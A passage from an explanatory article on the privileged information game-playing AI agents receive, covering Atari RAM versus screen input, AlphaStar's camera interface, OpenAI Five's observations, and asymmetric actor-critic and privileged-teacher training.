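Adding RAM to the screen input sometimes lowered scores. In Seaquest, the simple mixed network scored 489, compared with 1,808 for the screen network it contained, though in principle it could have matched that score by ignoring the RAM. Sygnowski and Michalewski also concluded that their RAM agents did not take into account Seaquest's counters for oxygen and rescued divers, which were part of their input. A log showing that an agent received a useful fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact improved its play.

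### Why raw bytes are hard to use

Programmers had only 128 bytes of memory, so they packed it tightly. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) describes games that store an object's type, its orientation and its distance from a reference point in the same byte. In Kangaroo, the player's position depends on several values, which represent height as a category instead of in pixels. Other bytes hold time counters or display details that are of no use to a player.

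Binary encoding also makes the console's memory harder to use. When an object moves one pixel, from horizontal position 127 to 128, all eight bits of the byte change, from 01111111 to 10000000. A weighted sum of the bits can still recover the number, but recognizing one particular position requires checking all eight together, and the features in the 2012 experiment combined only two. BASS, by contrast, had a ready-made feature for a green object in one tile and a red object in the next.

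Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, while neighbouring bytes of RAM may be unrelated. The deep Q-network for the screen therefore uses convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, so a network that has learned to detect a fish in one part of the Seaquest screen can detect one elsewhere. A network that reads RAM has to learn the meaning of each byte separately.

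Decoded positions, a form of structured observation, would avoid most of these problems, but someone first has to work out how to decode them. The same applies to the programs that read Game Boy memory for language models.

### How the screen became the expected input

ALE's default setting favoured the screen from the beginning, and deep Q-networks (DQN) made screen input the norm. Machado and colleagues describe the 2015 version of DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues note that its input of four recent greyscale images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, became standard. The screen also suited comparisons with people, who play by looking at it.

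In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a collection of test environments with a common interface. Its Atari games had separate RAM versions. For example, Adventure-v0 returned the screen, while Adventure-ram-v0 returned the memory. Researchers who named the environment in a paper therefore also disclosed whether the agent received the screen or the memory.

The Farama Foundation's current *Environments* page still lists these names, but version 0.11 of the software cut the registered Atari environments from 960 to 210. It kept two for each game, and both return the colour screen. Researchers can still request RAM through the obs_type setting, so readers now have to rely on them to report that setting.

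The evaluation advice of Machado and colleagues (journal version 2018) reinforced the screen-only convention without making it a rule. They expected an agent to do well without game-specific information, "generally perceiving the world through a video stream", but they also described RAM as a possible observation, alone or together with the image. By their account, then, an agent that reads RAM does not break the benchmark's rules, but it departs from the usual test and its results should be labeled as using RAM.

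More recent descriptions of ALE often present screen input as the default. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes its games as tasks "within a unified pixel-based interface". The RAM experiments are now mainly of historical interest because agents play Atari so well from the screen. Castro notes that some agents exceed human scores after just under two hours of play, and that many researchers regard the benchmark as saturated.

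Castro argues that ALE is still useful for studying how agents learn, provided that researchers state exactly how their software corresponds to the formal model. Many settings change what the agent receives, when a game ends or what counts as a reward. Researchers often keep their software library's defaults, which differ between libraries.

### Lost lives as extra information

One of these settings concerns lives. Many Atari games give the player several and often show on screen how many are left. ALE can also report the number directly to the software. This is a small privilege, since a person can usually see the same number, but it spares the agent from finding the life counter and learning what it means.

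The designers of the 2015 deep Q-network used the signal to end a training episode whenever the agent lost a life. To see why this helps, consider how the network learns. After each action, it moves its prediction towards a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the most reward the network expects from then on, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose that the agent loses a life, receives no reward and expects 50 more points from its remaining lives. With γ = 0.99, the target is 49.5. If it had survived, the target might have been only a little higher, so losing the life looks almost harmless. If the episode ends with the life, no future reward remains and the target is 0. The agent then learns quickly that dying is bad.

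Ending a training episode whenever the agent loses a life may make it too reluctant to lose one. Machado and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that this practice can reduce an agent's performance, possibly because the agent trains on a different game from the one used to evaluate it. The 2015 network was still scored over whole games, in which giving up a life can be worthwhile if it leads to enough points.

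Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, not when the agent loses a life. They question how useful the lives signal is, and they want agents to rely on as little game-specific information as possible. Castro found that ending episodes when a life is lost can have a large effect on a deep Q-network's scores. Dopamine and Gymnasium leave this setting off by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 turn it on. Two researchers can therefore run the same algorithm on the same game and unintentionally give their agents different information.

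### Gym's rule on diagnostic information

Gym also raised the question of how an agent should treat information returned alongside the observation. After each action, a Gym environment returned the observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a collection of diagnostic facts called info. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes an agent that takes only the first three as input.

According to *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (2020), OpenAI's rules explicitly barred agents from using info to gain an advantage and reserved it for development and debugging. The software did nothing to enforce this, since it returned info in the same reply as the observation. However, OpenAI ran public scoreboards and, according to *OpenAI Gym*, asked users to describe their algorithm in a write-up and link to their code. Readers could check any linked code to see whether the agent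 used info.

The wording was softer in later Gym documentation, which describes info as "helpful for debugging, learning, and logging" and lists "variables that are hidden from observations" as an example of what it might contain. "Learning" could mean either training the agent or tracking its training, so the description doesn't make clear what an agent may use.

The Farama Foundation's current ALE documentation recommends using info during play. In Breakout, Tennis and several other games, nothing happens after a lost life until the player presses a button, and the documentation recommends pressing it whenever the life count in info falls. A human player would see that the ball had gone and press the button. Code that presses it for an agent based on the life count probably adds little to the agent's score, but it would still violate a strict screen-only standard because it acts on a fact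 that did not come from the image.

### Reading objects from memory openly

Some researchers read the RAM because their work starts from a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues built OCAtari for research on agents that reason about objects. It runs the ALE games and keeps a list of each object's type, position, size and colour.

OCAtari has two ways of making the list of objects. The first looks for known colours in the parts of the image where an object can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle is the same colour as the score, but it always stays within a certain area of the screen. The second decodes the RAM. To find out what the bytes mean, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random agents and trained networks play the games while the image method tracked the objects. They then looked for bytes that changed along with an object's properties. They could also alter a byte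 and watch what happened on the screen.

Decoding the RAM was about 50 times faster on average than searching the image. On a scale that penalizes both missed objects and false detections, it scored 94% across seven games, compared with 77% and 31% for two neural networks designed to discover objects from Atari images. Delfosse and colleagues used their own image method as the reference for the RAM scores.

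The image method lists only the objects visible in a frame, while the RAM method also tracks objects that blink or pass behind others, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. The RAM list therefore contains slightly more information about those objects than the current frame does. But it also leaves out some of what the screen shows. OCAtari treats the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as background, so an agent that receives only the objects is not given the positions of the walls. OCAtari can provide both the object list and the screen.

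One legitimate use of the tool is oracle perception. If an agent plays badly from the screen, researchers can give it the correct positions to find out whether the problem is its vision or its decisions. They can also use the RAM to train the decision-making part of an agent with little computation, then adapt it to work with a neural network that finds objects in images. Delfosse and colleagues recommend their image method for testing such a network on individual frames, because a detector should not be penalized for missing an object that isn't visible.

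OCAtari also trained agents on the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. In eight games, these agents did at least as well as agents that learned from pixels with the same algorithm, which shows that the object lists are good enough to learn from. OCAtari's documentation of its methods makes clear that these are not screen-only results. Castro lists the tool among the useful extensions of ALE, as a way to study how agents learn with different amounts of information about what the image means.

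### A camera in front of the screen

At the other extreme, an agent can play with no data connection to the game. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a camera films a five-inch screen and a robot moves a standard Atari joystick. A small computer runs the games with ALE and shows them on the screen. The agent runs on a separate computer, which receives pictures from the camera and sends commands to the robot. The system costs less than $1,000 to build.

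The game keeps running while the agent decides what to do, whereas in most uses of ALE it pauses. Drawing a frame, capturing it and moving the joystick together take about 165 milliseconds, which Javed and colleagues compare to a typical human reaction time. A neural network needs additional time to choose an action.

The agent learned all six games the team tried, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, in runs of five and a half hours. The experiments took about 145 hours without anyone intervening. The physical set-up made play sensitive to details that do not exist in an emulator. Trained agents did worse in every game when the team moved them to a second robot of the same design. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it.

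This arrangement makes it much easier to be sure that an agent is not reading the game's memory during play, because the only path from the game to the agent runs through the camera. The agent may still see more than a human player would, since the display can show extra information. In Physical Atari, ALE still calculates the reward, and the display shows it beside the game as square markers similar to QR codes. One marker indicates whether the latest reward was 0, 1 or −1, and another changes with every new reward so that the software can count rewards that come in quick succession. Four more markers help the software locate the corners of the game image. The agent therefore receives everything "solely through vision", as Javed and colleagues put it, but it never has to read the score from the digits in the game.

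## StarCraft II and Dota 2: game interfaces against human eyes

The agents that beat professional players at StarCraft II and Dota 2 received lists of units and numbers through a programming interface, not a rendered picture of the game. In those matches the interface did not reveal enemies in the fog of war, so the disputes are mostly about information that the program received automatically but a human has to move a camera or click on a unit to see.

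### The map option in BWAPI

Programs had been playing the original StarCraft for years before that. They used BWAPI, the Brood War API, which dates from 2009 and lets a program read the game and give orders to individual units. By default it supplies only partial information so that, according to its project page, programmers can write "non-cheating AIs" that have to plan without seeing everything.

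An option called CompleteMapInformation removes the restriction. According to *class BWAPI.Unit*, from the documentation of bwapi-lua, a version for the Lua programming language, a program can access every unit in the game with the option on, but only currently visible units with it off.

The option also changes what a program can learn about units it has already seen. If the program damages an enemy tank that then retreats into the fog, it normally can't tell whether the tank survived. With complete information, it can check whether the tank still exists, and it gets a message whenever a unit dies anywhere on the map.

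This is the same information a map hack provides, but a program can't use it secretly. It has to turn the option on at the start of the game, and BWAPI then announces the change to all players. Tournament organizers can block the option with the Tournament Module, a referee program that can lock the default settings.

Even with the option off, a BWAPI program can read every visible unit on the map at once, which no human player can do. This favours nobody in a tournament between programs, since they all use the same interface, but it becomes a problem when the opponent is a person.

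### Three interfaces for StarCraft II

The research interface for StarCraft II began closer to the human view. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced a learning environment that DeepMind built with Blizzard, the game's publisher. Its Python component, PySC2, based observations and actions on the screen and mouse that people use, rather than on a list of units.

The environment supplied feature layers instead of the actual picture. Each layer is a grid that holds one kind of fact. The cells a tank covers contain the code for a tank in the unit-type layer, its health in the hit-point layer and its owner in the owner layer.

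The agent still has to look in the right place. One set of layers shows the area under the camera in detail, and another, the minimap, shows the whole world coarsely. Unit types and hit points appear only in the detailed set, so to see what is attacking a distant base, the agent has to move the camera there, as a person would.

The layers also differ from the human screen in smaller ways. The game uses a perspective camera, so nearer objects look larger and the far side of the view shows more ground. The layers use a flat, top-down projection in which every cell covers the same area. An agent therefore sees a little more at the front of the view and a little less at the back, and it cannot reproduce some actions in recorded human games. It receives no sound, although the designers planned to supply important alerts as data. It gets resources, build queues and the list of currently legal actions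 directly as numbers.

To check that this did not handicap agents badly, the researchers played the game from the feature layers themselves. They found that a 64 by 64 grid was enough for a person to pick out and control individual Zerglings, which are among the smallest units.

Vinyals and colleagues promised rendered images for a future release, partly to allow closer comparisons with human play. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents for playing* (2021) lists a render interface among the three that PySC2 then offered. An agent that uses this interface has to interpret the images itself.

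The raw interface is the least like the screen. It gives the agent a list of units and their attributes, with no picture or camera. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, used this interface in its best-known victories.

StarCraft II also has built-in computer opponents at ten levels of difficulty. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the strongest three "cheat by getting extra resources or privileged vision". Beating an opponent with privileged vision is more impressive, because that opponent sees more of the game than the agent does. It is still only modest evidence of skill, because the built-in opponents follow handwritten rules and are easy to exploit once a player has found their weaknesses. DeepMind usually tested against the Elite level, apparently the strongest of the seven that do not cheat.

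### AlphaStar without a camera

In December 2018, AlphaStar played five private games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. TLO was not playing the race he uses professionally, but MaNa was, and he was among the strongest players of that race.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that the agent could observe the attributes of all visible units on the map without moving a camera, "effectively playing with a zoomed out view of the game". David Silver, who co-led the project, told Synced (2019) that AlphaStar got whatever a human could have seen by moving the camera, but no units that were invisible or hidden by the fog of war. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a thread on a StarCraft community site, likewise described this as something like zooming out as far as possible, not a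 map hack.

No human player can zoom out that far, though, and StarCraft players deliberately try to divide their opponents' attention. If someone raids two bases at once, a human defender has to decide which fight to watch and may lose units in the other without noticing. AlphaStar received the health of every unit in both fights. Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who watched the broadcast of the results, thought some of the complaints about this were fair.

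DeepMind replied that AlphaStar seemed to have a focus of attention anyway, since its agents "switched context" about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as MaNa or TLO. That rate measures where AlphaStar acted rather than what it knew. A human who switches from one fight to another loses sight of the first, while AlphaStar could act in one place and still notice immediately when it was needed elsewhere.

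Many observers objected more strongly to the speed and precision of AlphaStar's actions. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considered this complaint mostly valid but harder to establish than it looked.

### The live loss to MaNa

After the private matches, DeepMind developed a version of AlphaStar that had to choose where to point a camera. It perceived only on-screen information and could direct actions only at places within its view. MaNa played one live game against a prototype of this version in January 2019 and won.

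One commenter in the community thread suggested that the headline should have reported AlphaStar's record as 10–0 with the raw interface and 0–1 with the camera. The commenter was right to separate the two records, but a single game with the camera is only weak evidence that AlphaStar had depended on seeing the whole map.

AlphaStar lost one of the eleven games. If the interface made no difference and the games were otherwise alike, the chance that this loss would fall on the camera game is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Counting only the six games against MaNa, it is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Either chance is high enough that the loss could easily have fallen on the camera game by coincidence.

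The games also differed in other ways. The prototype was a new agent that had trained for only seven days, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar. According to the thread, the prototype built mostly one type of unit, and MaNa won by scouting carefully and building an army well suited to defeating it. These tactics work well against an agent with a strategic weakness, regardless of what it can see.

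The loss does establish that a professional could beat this camera-using version, so nobody can simply extend the 10–0 record to it.

A training comparison gave DeepMind better evidence about the interface than the live game did. DeepMind trained two new agents against the same pool of AlphaStar opponents, one with the raw interface and one with the camera. The camera agent learned more slowly at first but nearly caught up. Its estimated rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard exceeded 7,000 MMR, the skill rating used in StarCraft II's online leagues, which put it above both MaNa and TLO. DeepMind took this to suggest that AlphaStar had beaten the two professionals through better decisions and not because of the raw interface.

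The experiment supports that conclusion only in part. The two agents earned their ratings against other programs, which may not have learned to overload an opponent's attention if they never needed to. Human professionals do this habitually. Playing through the camera could therefore be a small handicap on the internal leaderboard but a larger one in a match against MaNa.

### The camera in the published version

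The version that DeepMind tested on the public servers also used a camera. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2019). They point out that viewing the entire map at once, as earlier StarCraft programs often did, makes comparisons with humans difficult and rules out certain strategies against the program.

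The camera did not turn AlphaStar into a screen-only agent. The interface still supplied a list of up to 512 units and other objects, along with a coarse map. What changed was how much the list contained about an opponent's units:

| Opponent's unit | What AlphaStar received |
|---|---|
| In view of the camera | Type, health, status and other attributes |
| Visible to AlphaStar's units but outside the camera | Owner, position and whether the entry was live or a remembered snapshot |
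| Cloaked | Limited information, and only within the camera's view |
| Hidden by the fog of war | Nothing, apart from snapshots of buildings seen earlier |

The rule for cloaked units copies a detail of human play. Without a detector, a person can see a cloaked unit only as a faint distortion on the screen, and only while looking at that part of the map.

DeepMind said in an October 2019 announcement that AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. This limit works out to 264 actions a minute. If AlphaStar had moved the camera 30 times a minute, as often as the earlier version switched context, doing so would have used about 11% of its allowance.

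Some advantages remained. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the list included facts that people must infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until it can attack again, and units standing behind other units. AlphaStar could also select groups of its own units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a human can. In an online question-and-answer session after the January announcement, Vinyals and Silver confirmed that even the camera version at that time received a list of what it had built, although Vinyals added that the agent's memory would have retained this anyway.

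The *Nature* paper reports one direct measurement of how much the camera reduced performance. Agents trained only to imitate human games beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it.

The drop of nine percentage points is hard to generalize to the full AlphaStar. These agents had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by playing, and the January comparison suggests that such training recovers much of the loss. The built-in opponent also doesn't try to exploit a player's limited attention. Finally, the camera restricts actions as well as observations. For example, the agent can place buildings only within the camera's view. Some of the drop may therefore come from clumsier control rather than poorer information.

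On the public servers, the final camera-using agents won 61 of their 90 rated games against people. They won 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 as each of the other two races. These results placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. They are far better evidence about play with a limited camera than the ten wins in December or the loss in January.

Their Protoss rating of 6,275 was well below the rating of over 7,000 that DeepMind had estimated for its camera prototype nine months earlier. The internal estimate may have been too high, or the stricter limit on actions may have weakened the later agent. DeepMind changed too much between the two versions to tell which. The difference is a good reason to be cautious about the January claim that the camera hardly mattered, because that claim rested on the internal ratings.

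TLO advised DeepMind on the restrictions and is a co-author of the paper, so he was not a neutral judge of them. But he noticed that when he attacked in several places, the camera-using agent "doesn't always catch everything at the same time". Human players have the same weakness, and the zoomed-out view had protected the earlier version from it.

### What OpenAI Five received

OpenAI Five, which controlled a team of five heroes in Dota 2, had no camera and observed the game through the interface the game provides for computer-controlled players. OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot had used the same interface. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* noted that this gave that bot the distances between characters, which people have to judge by eye.

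*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, by the end of the project, each hero's network received 1,200 categorical values and 14,534 numbers at every time step. Most of these described up to 189 units. For each unit, the network received its position, the direction it was facing, its speed, its attack damage and its health, both current and at each of the previous 16 steps (about two seconds). For heroes, it also received their items, abilities and magical energy.

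The network received no current information about units in the fog. When an enemy hero disappeared, the list still included the last observation of that hero and the time since that sighting. A human player can remember the same facts, but only after noticing them.

OpenAI also interpreted some of the game data for the network in advance. Its scripts used visible events to estimate how long ago a unit last attacked and how many creeps, the minor units that fight for each side, were attacking it, since the game does not display either directly. The list also gave the number of creeps and heroes on the straight line between two heroes, which matters for spells that hit the first thing in their path.

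Humans have to click to get much of this information. In June 2018, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* quoted OpenAI as saying that the bots had the same information as people but instantly saw "positions, health, and item inventories that humans have to check manually".

In Dota 2, allies share vision, so whatever one hero sees is available to all five players. Each player on a human team still looks at one part of the map at a time and has to tell the others about anything important, but each of OpenAI's five networks received nearly the whole team's view at every step.

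OpenAI gave two reasons for not using the screen. It wanted to study strategy and planning rather than image processing, and rendering every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed for a project that already trained for ten months. The computing reason is hard to dispute. The research reason is also sound, provided that people treat the results as evidence about strategy and not about vision.

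OpenAI went further and said it did not believe the differences introduced "significant bias" into its comparisons with human players, but it offered no experiment to support this. It could have restricted the network to a movable view, as DeepMind did, and measured how much worse the network played. Without such a test, nobody knows how many of the network's wins depended on seeing everything at once.

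### "Basically cheating"

In 2018, after OpenAI Five won two consecutive games against a team of strong human players, Matthew Gault of Motherboard argued that the result owed much to restrictions on the game and an "inhuman advantage". Slashdot reproduced the article's headline, *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*, which became the best-known version of the complaint.

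*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews the dispute. Tournament organizers had disqualified human players for using mice programmed with sequences of actions, and Motherboard compared OpenAI Five to a whole team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Motherboard proposed that the agent learn from the picture on the screen instead.

The comparison with telepathy is partly right, because the five networks shared observations in a way that no human team can, though they kept separate memories and could not read one another's plans. "Cheating" fits less well. Unlike the cheaters whom Valve banned, OpenAI used an interface that the game provides for bots and openly described the data it supplied, and nobody had promised the audience a screen-only match. Still, OpenAI Five had privileged observations by the standard of ordinary human play, which limits what its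 victories show about playing as people do.

Canaan and colleagues report that the AI researcher Mike Cook viewed the project more favourably. He agreed that the interface helped, and pointed to moments when the agents interrupted spells or combined their abilities with coordination that seemed impossible for people. But he also noted gaps in their play that more information about visible units would not fill, such as trouble with unfamiliar tactics that they might never have met in training.

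Canaan and colleagues object to Motherboard's remedy of counting only play from pixels. They argue that research on game-playing would then have to wait until computer vision was essentially solved, even though most people don't think of an expert player as someone who recognizes patterns of pixels. They also doubt that playing from pixels would make the contest equal. A program could still measure from the image whether a target is in range more accurately than a person can, while a person who sees a picture of fire already knows to avoid it.

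Their argument justifies research with game-state interfaces, but OpenAI's claim about human players needed stronger support. A project with good reasons to skip vision should still tell readers roughly how much its agent gains by playing without a camera. An agent can use a camera without vision, as AlphaStar's final version did when it played with a movable camera but never processed an image of the screen.

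Receiving observations as data did not guarantee that OpenAI Five would win. In 2018 it lost to professionals at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It got better through more training and other improvements, not through a new advantage in what it could observe. These results don't show whether the 2019 version could have beaten OG with a human-like view of the game.

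### Agents that play from images

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents did learn from the pixels of their own first-person view, with points from the game guiding their learning. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, trained them on a team mode of the shooter Quake III Arena in which each side tries to steal the other's flag. In a tournament with human players, the agents won more often than strong humans did.

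An agent with a first-person view still has to do much of the work of inspecting the scene. When it turns to watch a doorway, it stops seeing the corridor behind it, and it has no list showing that an opponent has arrived there. It therefore has to interpret the image as well as decide where to look, whereas AlphaStar's camera interface required only the decision about where to look.

Racing offers a more direct contrast because researchers have built strong agents of both kinds for the same series of games. Sony AI's GT Sophy, which beat leading Gran Turismo drivers, received the shape of the track ahead and the positions of other cars as data. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco et al., 2024) describes an agent that received an image from the car's point of view in place of this global information. It outperformed the best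 human drivers in time trials, with one car on the track at a time.

The later racer is not quite a screen-only agent, because it also received measurements that a real car could make on board, such as its velocity, and its training used global information that it did not have while racing. Even so, it exceeded human performance without receiving exact track positions during a race, though it may have been slower than an agent that receives them. This result is for a task in which nearly everything important lies in front of the car. In StarCraft, much of what matters is off the screen, and an agent that reads the picture well would still have to work out where to point the camera.

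### The Grok 5 challenge

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, try to beat the best human team at League of Legends in 2026 without most of these interface advantages. It would watch the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with normal eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a human. T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, replied that it was ready.

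It is unconfirmed whether the match has taken place, but its terms are the strictest anyone has proposed for a contest of this kind. Grok would see the game only through a camera, as in Physical Atari. It would have to move the view around the map and click on things to inspect them, and each look would use up some of its limited clicks.

A camera could still give the model more information than human players have. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so a player watching a fight may miss a warning on the minimap in the corner. A camera can capture the whole monitor in equal detail, even if it resolves no more at any one point than a good eye does. The organizers would also have to decide how five copies of the model may communicate. If each copy received the images from all five screens, Grok would have the shared view that Motherboard called telepathy, without reading any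 values from the game.

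## Hidden state used only during training

The vision-based Gran Turismo agent used exact track positions during training but not when racing. Researchers call this asymmetric learning. They often use it because a simulator can supply the true state while an agent learns, and the finished agent can still act on ordinary observations alone.

The extra information cannot raise the best possible score, J(O), because the finished policy still has the observation function O. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, describe the optimal policies as equivalent with or without hidden state in training, and the promised benefit as faster learning. Training usually stops well short of the best possible policy, so an agent that learns faster is often much stronger when training ends.

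### A critic that receives the state

Many agents learn with two networks. The actor, or policy, chooses actions. The critic predicts future reward during training, and researchers can delete it afterwards without changing how the agent plays.

Let J(θ) be the expected return of an actor with adjustable parameters θ, and let hₜ be its history of observations and actions up to step t. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

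∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

The last factor is the change that makes action aₜ more likely, and Q(hₜ, aₜ) is the return the agent can expect after taking that action. Actions that lead to high returns therefore become more common. To reduce noise, the learning algorithm usually replaces Q with an error computed from the critic's predictions V:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ).

If δₜ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

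A critic with access to the simulator can estimate value from the state, V(s), instead of from the history of observations, V(h), so it does not have to infer the situation from a long series of images. But this also causes an error. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) traces it to the fact that the state determines how the game will behave but not how the agent will behave, because the agent acts on what it has observed.

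Suppose an agent in the tiger problem follows the best plan, which is to listen until one side leads by three reports and then open a door. Listening does not move the tiger, so a state-only critic predicts the same value before and after each listen. The error δ for listening is therefore always −1, the penalty for listening, however useful the report was. The critic's single value settles at 5.16, the plan's average return over a whole episode.

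When one side leads by two, opening a door is worth 6.68 on average, so δ for opening is 6.68 − 5.16 = 1.52, compared with −1 for listening again. Training therefore pushes the agent to open a door at this point, which lowers its average return to 3.99. A critic that received the history would value this position at 7.84 for an agent that keeps listening. For opening, δ would then be −1.17, and the agent would keep its better plan of listening again.

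Early in training, an agent can get stuck on a worse policy. An agent that opens a door after a single report averages −7.5, and opening at that point is worth −6.5. With a state-only critic, δ is +1 for opening and −1 for listening again, so the agent never learns to listen twice.

Baisero and Amato prove the general result. Two histories can imply the same belief about the state but lead the agent to act differently. Their true values then differ, but a state-only critic's average prediction is the same for both, so it is wrong for at least one. They also show that V(s) is generally not even well defined for an agent with memory, because it would have to average over histories of every possible length. The problem disappears if each observation reveals the whole state and the agent needs only the latest one, but such a game has no hidden state.

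Their remedy is to give the critic both the history and the state. For any history,

V(h) = E[ V(h, s) | h ],

which means that the new predictions, averaged over the states that the history allows, equal the values the formula needs. Replacing Q(h, a) with Q(h, s, a) therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Baisero and Amato tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per setting. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent has to visit a priest to find out which way heaven lies, and only the agents whose critic received both inputs learned to do it. The state-only critic was competitive in just one of the eight.

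Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps, even though the formula needs only V(h), because it is a convenient feature that saves the critic from learning its own summary of the history. If so, a privileged critic benefits in much the same way as an agent given a list of units, because both get information in a form that is easier to use.

### Newer theory and measured gains

Lambrechts and colleagues explain the speed advantage more precisely. An agent with limited memory can confuse histories that imply different beliefs, which they call aliasing. Their bound on an ordinary critic's error includes a term that grows with the distance between the true belief and the belief that the agent's memory supports. If the critic also receives the state, this term is zero, but a different error, in fitting the actor's update, may grow. Their proof assumes a linear critic and a fixed rule for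 updating memory, whereas most current agents learn both with neural networks.

Two later results make the method easier to use. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the gradient. In its experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) shows that the critic can use the actor's memory and the state instead of keeping its own record of the history, because the memory determines the actor's next action and the state determines what happens after that.

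Louette and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that uses a camera to chase another drone. Their critic learned faster than one with a separate memory, but it was only slightly better than a state-only critic, and only in an arena where a wall could hide the target. The bias that Baisero and Amato identified can evidently do little harm in some tasks and severe harm in others. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that asymmetric training still lacks a detailed justification for agents that learn a model of their world.

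AlphaStar provides the best-known measurement in games. Vinyals and colleagues gave its critic information from both players' perspectives "during training only", while the actor kept the restricted view it used in matches. In a simplified test with one map and one match-up, agents trained with this critic won an average of 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents whose critic lacked the opponent's information. In the same set-up, removing two of AlphaStar's improvements to the learning algorithm reduced the win rate only from 82% to 49%. The test used much less training than the full system, so it doesn't show whether the weaker agents would eventually have caught up.

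Results elsewhere range from large to negligible. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trained controllers to cope with failed thrusters. Giving the critic the true faults raised a memoryless actor's success rate from 4.8% to 66.4% without changing the actor's inputs or architecture. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) studied training on mathematics problems. At the end of an answer, a privileged critic explained 97% of the variation in final rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet accuracy on validation problems differed by at most 0.9 percentage points, so a critic that predicts outcomes better does not necessarily produce a better actor.

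### A teacher that cheats

Unlike a privileged critic, which only evaluates an actor's choices, a privileged teacher can demonstrate better ones. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used such a teacher to train a driving agent in CARLA, an urban driving simulator.

1. A hand-written autopilot that reads the simulator's internal state drives for about four hours, producing roughly 157,000 recorded frames.
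2. The teacher, a neural network, learns to copy these drives from an exact overhead map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians nearby. It predicts the next points the car should drive to.
3. The student learns to predict the teacher's points from a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".
4. The student then drives, and the teacher supplies the correct points wherever the student ends up, including in positions that the autopilot never reached.

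Chen and colleagues say openly that only the teacher cheats. The teacher can learn to act without also learning to see, which then lets the student concentrate on seeing.

Copying a privileged teacher was not enough. On one set of test routes, a student that copied the autopilot directly completed 20%, while one that copied the teacher on the same recorded drives completed 16%. Correcting the student while it drove raised the teacher-trained result to 64%. Training on the teacher's output for every possible command, not just the current one, alone raised it to 96%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The privileged map was therefore useful mainly because it made it possible to train a teacher that could provide outputs for any position and any command.

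On the NoCrash benchmark, in heavy traffic with an unfamiliar town and weather, the student completed 85% of routes, compared with 67% for the best earlier system. In a later version of the simulator, on empty roads in unfamiliar weather, the teacher completed every route and the student 70%, which gives some indication of how much the student still lost by relying on its sensors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the method's influence to the finished agent driving from its sensors alone.

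### When copying fails

Copying works badly when the student needs to do something the teacher never has to do. In the tiger problem, a teacher that sees through the doors always opens the safe one and never listens. Every episode starts out looking the same to the student, but the teacher opens the left door in half of them and the right door in the other half. The student therefore learns to open a door at random and averages −45, while the teacher earns 10 and an agent that can't see through the doors but listens first can earn 5.16.

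Correcting the student during its own play, which helped so much in driving, does not help here because the teacher advises opening a door no matter what the student has or hasn't heard. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) uses the same example to show why a student taught this way cannot learn to listen.

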